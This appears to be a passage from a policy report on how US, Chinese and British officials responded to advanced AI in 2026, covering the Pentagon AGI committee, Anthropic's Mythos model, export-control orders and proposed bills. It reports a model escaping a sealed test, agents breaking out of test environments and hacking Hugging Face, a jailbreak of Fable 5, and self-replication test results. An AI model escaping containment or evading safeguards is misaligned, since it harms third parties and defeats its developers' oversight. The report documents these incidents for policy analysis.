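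The committee's members could change the Pentagon's plans and spending if they agreed that AGI was close, but they are among its busiest officials. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, so its members may hand the work to subordinates with less power. Those subordinates might then write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the difficult disagreements. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon has used similar committees to get things done on software and autonomous systems, so this one might work too.

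Congress authorised money for other parts of the same act, including $150 million a year for two years to restrict American investment in sensitive foreign technologies, as Kraus notes. Section 1535 therefore reaches the assessment and organisation levels in law, but not the resources level. It gives the government no authority over AI companies.

Section 1533, the act's other main provision for assessing AI, covers models the Pentagon already uses. A separate team must develop a common way of assessing them by June 2027 and apply it to major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research. An experimental AI far more capable than the rest might have only a few dozen users, and so could be exempt from assessment.

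### Whether the committee has met

The law required the defence secretary to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. A month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth to ask for a briefing on it within 60 days. In the letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggested questions that a serious assessment of AGI would have to answer. Could AI become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and would that give one country a lasting lead? How would the United States know if China were close to this? Could China hide an advanced project in secret data centres, and would their power use or cooling reveal them?

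Before AGI existed, Banks understood why it might matter to national security. He admitted that nobody knew how fast it would come, and argued that this was a reason to prepare for several possibilities. But his letter concentrates on China. He asks how the United States would detect rapid AI self-improvement there, though American companies were more likely to achieve it first.

As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether Hegseth had formed the committee on time or whether it had met. Stanley, who holds a seat on the committee by law, didn't mention it in his statement to Congress six weeks after the deadline. The lack of public information is only weak evidence of neglect, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's formation or meetings, and the committee could be working in secret.

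The law requires the committee to meet at least once every three months, so it could meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, which should show whether the committee has done any real work. The committee expires eleven months after that due date and does not have to report again.

Some legislators were already asking for more. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists proposals for the next defence act that would add progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military and make Stanley's office responsible for addressing threats from AGI. In June Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have specialist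 staff, crisis plans and a permanent team tracking foreign AGI projects. It would also revive the idea of studying a secure, Pentagon-led project to build AGI.

Harrigan's proposal addresses the main weakness of Section 1535, which is that it gives an important job to people who already work full-time on other things. The proposal would require at least half the technical staff to have graduate training in AI or equivalent experience, and the Pentagon would have to tell Congress every year how many of the posts it had filled.

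## The United States since the Mythos model of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, six days after the deadline for forming the Pentagon's AI Futures committee, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. This gave the government a more concrete reason to think about advanced AI, and its reaction is the best test so far of whether a visible sign of AI's capabilities prompts officials to act. The announcement came on a known date, and the administration had spent more than a year removing restrictions on AI, so its earlier plans can't easily explain a change of course.

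The test is imperfect because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and some of what it did to the company may have had little to do with the model.

### What Mythos could do

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes that an attacker could use to crash a machine or take control of it. The most dangerous are "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the program's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of these within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them.

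One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the mistake. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) adds that when Anthropic asked the model to try to escape from a sealed-off test environment, it got out and emailed one of the developers to tell him.

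Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Officials could therefore take the announcement as news about hacking or about how fast AI as a whole was advancing. Most of the disagreement about what the government has done since is over which way officials took it.

Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model to exploit software flaws before anyone could fix them. It gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

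Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, thought the danger was "more on the real side" this time (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found it more capable than earlier ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese developers to offer them for free download a year to a year and a half after that, so withholding Mythos could only delay their spread.

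### The meetings of April

The first cabinet-level response came on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Officials moved this fast partly because Anthropic had already been talking to them about the model. The meeting counts only as attention on the five-level scale, though it had a practical purpose.

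On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos for itself. When reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). If he meant it, a few senior officials were changing the government's approach to AI with little involvement from him.

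The meeting was awkward because the same government was trying to drive Anthropic out of federal business. Early in the year the Pentagon had demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump announced that the government would never do business with the company again, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label no administration had given an American company before. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked Trump's instruction to all agencies to stop using its products.

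By late April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos anyway, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The military's use of Anthropic's tools was growing while it argued in court that they endangered national security. It's unclear what the NSA did with the model, though other organisations mostly used it to look for security flaws in their own systems.

The NSA's choice is better evidence than any speech that part of the security establishment valued Mythos, because the agency had to act against its own department's policy. But spy agencies have long wanted better ways to break into computers and protect their own, so the NSA would have had good reason to want Mythos even if no one there took AGI seriously.

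The White House also began to influence who else could have the model. When Anthropic planned to add roughly 70 companies, for a total of about 120, officials objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). If officials feared that new customers would leave less capacity for the government, they were already treating the model as a strategic asset to ration.

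Anthropic worked with the government and others for weeks before announcing on 2 June that it was expanding access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations. This kind of informal influence, which Seth Herd had predicted, gave the government some practical control over Mythos before anyone had invoked a legal power.

### Two directives in June

Officials inside the administration were discussing a much stronger measure. Hassett suggested requiring companies to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug makers do with the Food and Drug Administration. Such a requirement would have reached the authority level. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that people close to Silicon Valley pushed back, and the White House settled on a voluntary process.

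Trump set up that process on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The NSA develops classified tests of how well models can hack, and its director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order explicitly doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

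The NSA's threshold is the closest the American government has come to building an alarm in advance, as Katja Grace proposed. But it covers only hacking, and no one has to act when a model crosses it. A model able to replace a laboratory's researchers would probably code well enough to cross it too, but the tests would identify the model as a hacking tool, and officials might learn little about its effect on AI research. The order reached the assessment and organisation levels only for hacking.

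Three days later Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, plan secure computing centres and create a reserve of outside AI experts. It also requires them to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to protect the most advanced AI from theft. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and strengthening data-centre security.

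Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two directives as a shift towards a more "custodial" policy. Klare attributes the shift partly to Mythos and to evidence of AI models getting around their makers' restrictions, and partly to the dispute with Anthropic. The dispute explains much of the memorandum, under which agencies must ensure that no company can switch off or alter an AI system that troops depend on, and must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly defy the policy. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum mainly as a push for speed and for protection against foreign spies.

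Neither June directive mentions AGI. The memorandum replaced Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, which had called for tests of whether AI can build dangerous AI, and the public text of the two directives doesn't restore those tests. The government paid much more attention to AI in 2026 than in 2024, but its public directives no longer called for checks for automated AI research. A classified annex, due in September, may have restored them.

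The memorandum prioritizes research on "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor and correct a system. This research could help with both AGI and present AI. But much of the memorandum depends on money Congress would have to provide, so it does not reach the resources level.

### The order that cut off access

On 9 June Anthropic gave an improved model, Mythos 5, to selected organisations and released a restricted version called Fable 5 to the public. When a user asked Fable for something dangerous, a weaker model answered instead or the request went unanswered. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use either model. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both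 models off for everyone. An American official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak the company knew of as asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear technical standards for when it could do so.

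The legal basis for the letter was new and shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule meant to keep American goods from foreign military intelligence services. The department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as a controlled technology. For years it had advised companies that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to change that, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked the power. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued.

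Whatever the courts decide, the government had reached the authority level, at least in practice, 66 days after the announcement of Mythos. By comparison, more than three years passed between Roosevelt's first briefing on nuclear weapons and his approval of the bomb factories. Sending a letter is far easier than building a factory, so this comparison makes the officials of 2026 look better than they should. But they did have to override their own policy, made only ten days earlier, of leaving companies free to release their models.

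The letter controlled access to finished models and gave the government no say over training new ones. It was also secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that, without broader rules, private letters to single companies may be the only tool the department has, and that they leave the public unsure what the threat is. Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic to punish it.

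The dispute can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI faced pressure too. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes this as the start of a system of government control over frontier model releases, with officials improvising the rules.

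Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. The same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the best models to nuclear weapons.

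The episode may make the next signal harder to see. Anthropic had told officials about Mythos voluntarily, and two months later it had to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers for more than two weeks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which the government acts on what it learns and leaves alone what companies conceal. A company that found a dangerous biological ability in its next model might now hesitate to report it. In his argument for hope, Luke Muehlhauser assumed that signals would be visible, but when most of the evidence is inside private companies, that depends partly on how the government treats companies that disclose it.

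### Agents that broke out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Willison (2026) calls that break-in an accidental attack by OpenAI. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in late September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins began.

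These incidents were closer than Mythos to the predictions of people worried about AGI. In April people feared that criminals or spies would misuse a powerful tool. In the summer the companies lost control of their own agents despite trying to contain them. Officials who took loss of control seriously should have found these incidents at least as alarming as a trick for getting past Fable's safeguards.

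The public response was milder. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was arranging secret safety measures with the companies, and that legislators were attacking its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Because the measures are unpublished, outsiders cannot say with confidence where they belong on the scale. They are organisation at most if companies can abandon them at will, but they come closer to authority, at least over Anthropic, if they are backed by Lutnick's threat to restore controls.

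Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, since publishing a list of weaknesses in a laboratory's containment would help attackers. But it also prevents Congress and rival governments from knowing whether the agreements contain anything substantive. The safest conclusion is that the administration noticed the incidents and wanted the companies to deal with them, which is a much weaker response than the one it made in June.

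### A hoax, a new name and an accord

On 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports. The remark shows that the year's events hadn't persuaded him of the most extreme danger, but it doesn't show that he thought AI unimportant, as he was about to give it a grander name.

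At the United Nations that month, Trump argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between two replacements, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". On 29 September he signed an order telling agencies to use the new term. The term covers whatever American law already defines as AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

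The order doesn't belong anywhere on the scale because it only commits the government to using a word. The word's definition could matter more. If Congress adopted one that singled out AI able to do most human work, agencies would have a legal category for AGI. If it kept the current meaning, a law on "Super Intelligence" could cover nearly every computer system in the government without specifically addressing AGI.

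*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that six companies signed a separate document that day, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

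Basu regards the accord as Washington's answer to the summer's safety failures. It is a weak answer, because the companies that had lost control of their agents promised to supervise themselves, and the accord gives officials no way to punish a company that breaks its promise. It did get the heads of competing companies to publicly endorse outside evaluation, and it refers vaguely to future laws. On the scale, it counts as attention from the president and some organisation by the companies, with no new power for the state.

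On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and Wiles. Its job is to keep America ahead in AI, protect the public's interests, and consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups.

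The Force reaches the organisation level. Its leadership is significant because the official who oversees all the American intelligence agencies now also coordinates AI policy, and he can ask those agencies what foreign laboratories are doing. But Trump mentioned no budget or new legal powers when he announced the group, and its goal of leading the world in AI is broad enough to keep it busy without considering AGI. Its members, like those of the Pentagon's AGI committee, already have demanding jobs.

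### Recognition, or a reaction to hacking

Optimists can make a good case from these eight months. A company demonstrated a dangerous ability, and cabinet officials acted on it the same day. An administration that had treated regulation as an obstacle then tested models, influenced who could use them and stopped two of the best from operating. No catastrophe had forced it to act, and most voters did not yet care. Governments also often recognise a technology through its first threatening use. British officials in 1940 saw that an atomic bomb mattered without having a theory of the nuclear age, and American officials may likewise see where AI is heading without using the word "AGI".

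On the other reading, the government took Mythos seriously as a hacking tool. The bankers' meeting, the NSA's tests and the June letter were all about attacks on computers, a danger that security agencies have understood for decades and already have offices for. Less familiar dangers, such as agents escaping their developers' control, led to private agreements and a voluntary accord. Officials also relaxed quickly once a particular problem seemed to be under control. No government body was responsible for AGI itself, apart from the Pentagon committee that Congress had imposed.

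Officials who saw Mythos as part of a trend of improving AI would prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown, while those who saw only a hacking problem would prepare for more hacking. Either group would have reacted quickly to Mythos, so the speed of the response can't show which view officials held.

Rosen and Covino wrote the memo *After Mythos* while the White House was still considering its response. The memo describes Mythos as "one signal in a broader trajectory" and recommends steps to address more than cyberattacks. The table compares some of those steps with the public text of the two June directives.

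| Rosen and Covino's proposal | What the June directives provide |
|---|---|
| Protect frontier models from theft and sabotage | Partnerships with willing companies |
| Track rivals' AI, with warning signs tied to planned responses | Priority for intelligence on foreign AI, but no warning signs or planned responses |
| A reserve of vetted outside experts for emergencies | A reserve of outside experts |
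| Tests of the models companies use internally | Voluntary access to models with strong hacking abilities, before release |
| Tests for loss of control and for automated AI research | None |
| At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a basis in law | None; the NSA judges which models are dangerous |

The government did best on proposals that would help against a foreign rival or a hacker, and worst on those that matter mainly if AI becomes able to improve itself or escape control. Testing models before release is also a poor substitute for testing the ones companies use internally, because a company could automate its research with a model it never releases. This pattern supports the second reading, at least for the White House.

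Secrecy makes that judgment less certain. The classified annex, the agreements with the companies and the NSA's work could contain plans for AGI, and an intelligence service that had such plans would probably not announce them. Public documents also understated what Biden's officials believed. But secret plans can't explain why the administration chose a voluntary accord instead of a legal duty, since it could have imposed the duty and still kept the details classified.

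A better test would be how the government responds to a signal that has nothing to do with hacking. The clearest so far is METR's October study, which found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A government that understood the general trend would want its own people to measure that acceleration at every leading company, without redactions. There is no public sign that the study influenced the administration as Mythos did, although two months is a short time and the Force was new.

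Even a narrow reaction can be useful later. The NSA now has a process for testing frontier models, to which it could add tests of AI research. Officials and company leaders know each other, and the Commerce Department has shown that it will interrupt a major product. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would rather build up CAISI, the government's main source of expertise on AI, because otherwise intelligence agencies may take over by default and favour secrecy and central control. They think the next danger could be harder to handle than Mythos. Companies can repair software in weeks, but vaccines and protective equipment take much longer, and nobody can recall a freely downloadable model once people have copied it.

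### Three bills before Congress

The administration set up most of its new arrangements through executive action, so it or a later president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's. Only Congress can make such powers last. As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

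Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three because the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, though the regulator could still stop a model it judged dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as Hassett had suggested in the spring. This approval would come too late if the main danger arose while the company was still using the model internally.

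The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with AGI. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see research speeding up before the public did. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, as happened in the summer's break-ins. And it would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, an authority over development that neither the June letter nor the accord provided.

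These proposals are the best evidence that Washington has reacted to more than hacking. Some legislators have understood that the pace of AI development may need controlling, and have written down how they would do it. But they have only proposed these powers, which shows attention rather than action. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028, after AI had replaced a company's researchers according to the shortest forecasts.

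Time is also short because the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Trump could veto whatever the next Congress sends him, and his position is hard to predict. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

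## How China, Britain and the European Union see AGI

Trump's condition for guardrails is that they not leave the United States far behind China, so American policy depends partly on what Washington believes about Beijing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many intelligent people in the AI industry used this argument to defend American strategy to him after admitting they weren't experts on China.

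The argument assumes that China's leaders see AGI much as Americans do, which would mean that several great powers have recognised AGI independently or learned about it from one another. If China's leaders see it differently, the United States may be racing against a country with a different goal.

### What China's leaders have written down

Chinese Communist Party leaders set priorities in documents that ministries and provinces must carry out, so analysts study the wording closely. The table shows the most ambitious passage and the main concern of each of four such documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates the first three passages. Yang (2026) quotes the fourth in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a Party journal.

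| Text | Most ambitious passage | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | Research on models and theory for "general artificial intelligence" | Making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" | Self-reliance in chips and software, and practical applications |
| "AI Plus" programme, August 2025 | A "revolutionary leap in productive forces" | Getting AI into science, industry and government, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
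| Five-year plan, 2026 | A deep transformation of how people produce things | Extending AI Plus with China's data and factories |

None of these passages defines AGI or gives it a deadline or a budget, and the 2017 reference is one topic in a long list. But China's leaders do regard AI as a strategic asset. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Xi Jinping called it a key lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. Chen and Li (2026), in *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, warned in the People's Daily that AI is increasingly "winner takes all", meaning that once one country's products become the standard, others find it hard to switch. That is a reason to hurry even if AGI never arrives.

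Yang explains that, in the official view, AI remains an extension of human labour however clever its algorithms, and its ultimate role is as a new "production tool". He warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. In Marxist theory, the tools a society uses show how far its economy has developed, so this doctrine makes AI very important but leaves little room for an AI with aims of its own.

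### A phrase with two meanings

Much of the debate over Beijing's intentions depends on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI. It can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that does many different tasks. The Politburo first used the term in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, an article in the People's Daily soon explained that the leaders meant AI that can do multiple tasks, and that it was still at an early stage.

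The Jamestown Foundation translates the term as AGI throughout and concludes that the Chinese government has pursued AGI increasingly openly since 2017. Its best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two national ministries backed in 2020 to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths" to AGI, including robots and systems modelled on the brain. On this account, applications pay for frontier research and make it politically popular, so the leaders' talk of factories and hospitals doesn't show that they are indifferent to AGI.

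CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most described routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. It concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. Another CSET paper, *Wuhan's AI Development*, describes a trial in the city of AI agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Beijing scientists had proposed this approach in 2021 as another way to reach AGI.

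The Jamestown Foundation's case is weaker when it counts the AI agents and large models in AI Plus as "applied AGI". By that standard, the Pentagon's chatbot platform would also be an AGI programme. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that when the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it grouped them with the metaverse and humanoid robots, and planned data centres with only 1,024 advanced chips each. In early 2025, ChinaTalk thought the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) agreed. In September 2026, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* still described Chinese officials as focused on control and adoption.

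Experts had become less certain by then, mainly because of China's companies. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to be devoted to building AGI. He also cites a growing number of Chinese papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI more than most people realise. In November, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

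The American case shows that a company's ambitions don't reveal what its government believes. Liang met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, but ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the government promised only more AI applications in the report it published soon afterwards. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that China's leaders now care about AI more than any other technology, but that, unlike Americans, they don't judge every new result by whether it means AGI is close. That would put Beijing closest to the third view, that governments value AI but don't plan for AGI.

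### Money, chips, passports and generals

Spending is a clearer signal than vocabulary. Alibaba's plan to invest about $52 billion in computing over three years was the largest investment in AI infrastructure ever by a private Chinese company. That is about $17.5 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined capital investment in 2024. The Bank of China announced a larger programme of about $140 billion over five years, but it also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, America's four largest technology investors announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026.

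ChinaTalk's believer replies that China would build bigger computing clusters if American export controls didn't deny it the chips. The sceptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across small data centres that often stood partly idle.

Brookings reports that after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chip makers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have bought every chip it could get and worried about its own industry later. Limiting imports makes more sense for a government that expects a contest lasting decades and doesn't want to depend on a rival for chips.

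China guards its AI researchers more closely than its spending would suggest. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports that spring said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These measures show that officials considered AI expertise sensitive, but they are weak evidence of how officials saw AGI, because China also restricts the travel of many civil servants and employees of state companies.

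Chinese officers' published writings are also mostly about using AI as a weapon, though armies publish little about their most secret work. China's armed forces have officially prepared for "intelligentised" warfare since 2019. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the analyst Elsa Kania, described Chinese officers who expected machines to fight faster than human minds could follow. Combat at that speed doesn't require AGI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET, reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles on military AI and found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust.

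China is well ahead of the United States in establishing government control over AI releases. Companies must pass a government security review and register an AI service before offering it to the public, and Baidu waited months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot. Officials designed this system largely to control political speech, and it wouldn't catch a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Still, Beijing could use its existing power over releases to address other dangers faster than Congress could pass a law.

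### Beijing after Mythos

Anthropic gave Chinese officials no access to Mythos. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that by late June security companies and state universities were building AI agents and training specialists to counter such models. Zafar's *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026) reports that in early July officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to AI, and were considering a national security law against its theft. Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes officials who publicly championed open AI but privately feared that the United States could turn Mythos, a closed model, into a weapon.

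Minister of State Security Chen Yixin made the worry public in September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as calling Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. He listed six dangers from AI and put the threat to the Party's political security first.

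The head of China's main intelligence service saw the models much as American officials had, as hacking tools. The summer's break-ins drew a different reaction on the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) begins by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened. It compares OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong explains why an AI with no malice can still do harm while pursuing a narrow goal, and concludes that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk.

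Zhong and the People's Daily also used the incident to China's advantage. Zhong blamed America's market-led policy for neglecting safety. Meng (2026), in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, pointed out that safeguards had stopped several closed models from helping Hugging Face's engineers analyse the attack, so the engineers used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2. Meng also mentioned that the authorities had ordered a mandatory national standard for the security of AI agents.

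Official warnings then became more explicit. In mid-September, at about the time Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, China's internet regulator issued a non-binding framework that names loss of control as a core risk. In November an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though the article didn't propose slowing down and may not signal a change of policy.

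These warnings predate Mythos. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published two months earlier, carried an interview in which the scientist Zeng Yi urged caution. In July, Xi called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI under human control, and Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, was still explaining that position in the People's Daily in December. In public, the Party has therefore acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI more readily than the White House has. But the Party risks little by publishing warnings, especially when the accidents happen to American companies, and it still advises developing AI both quickly and safely.

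### Britain's early start

The British government recognised the hazard earlier than almost any other. In a speech in October 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that humanity might lose control of superintelligent AI in an extreme and unlikely case. In the same speech he announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on loss of control, although some people had feared that "security" meant it would stop studying less conventional dangers. In July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In December its *Frontier AI Trends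 Report* (2025) gave results from simplified tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The success rate had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

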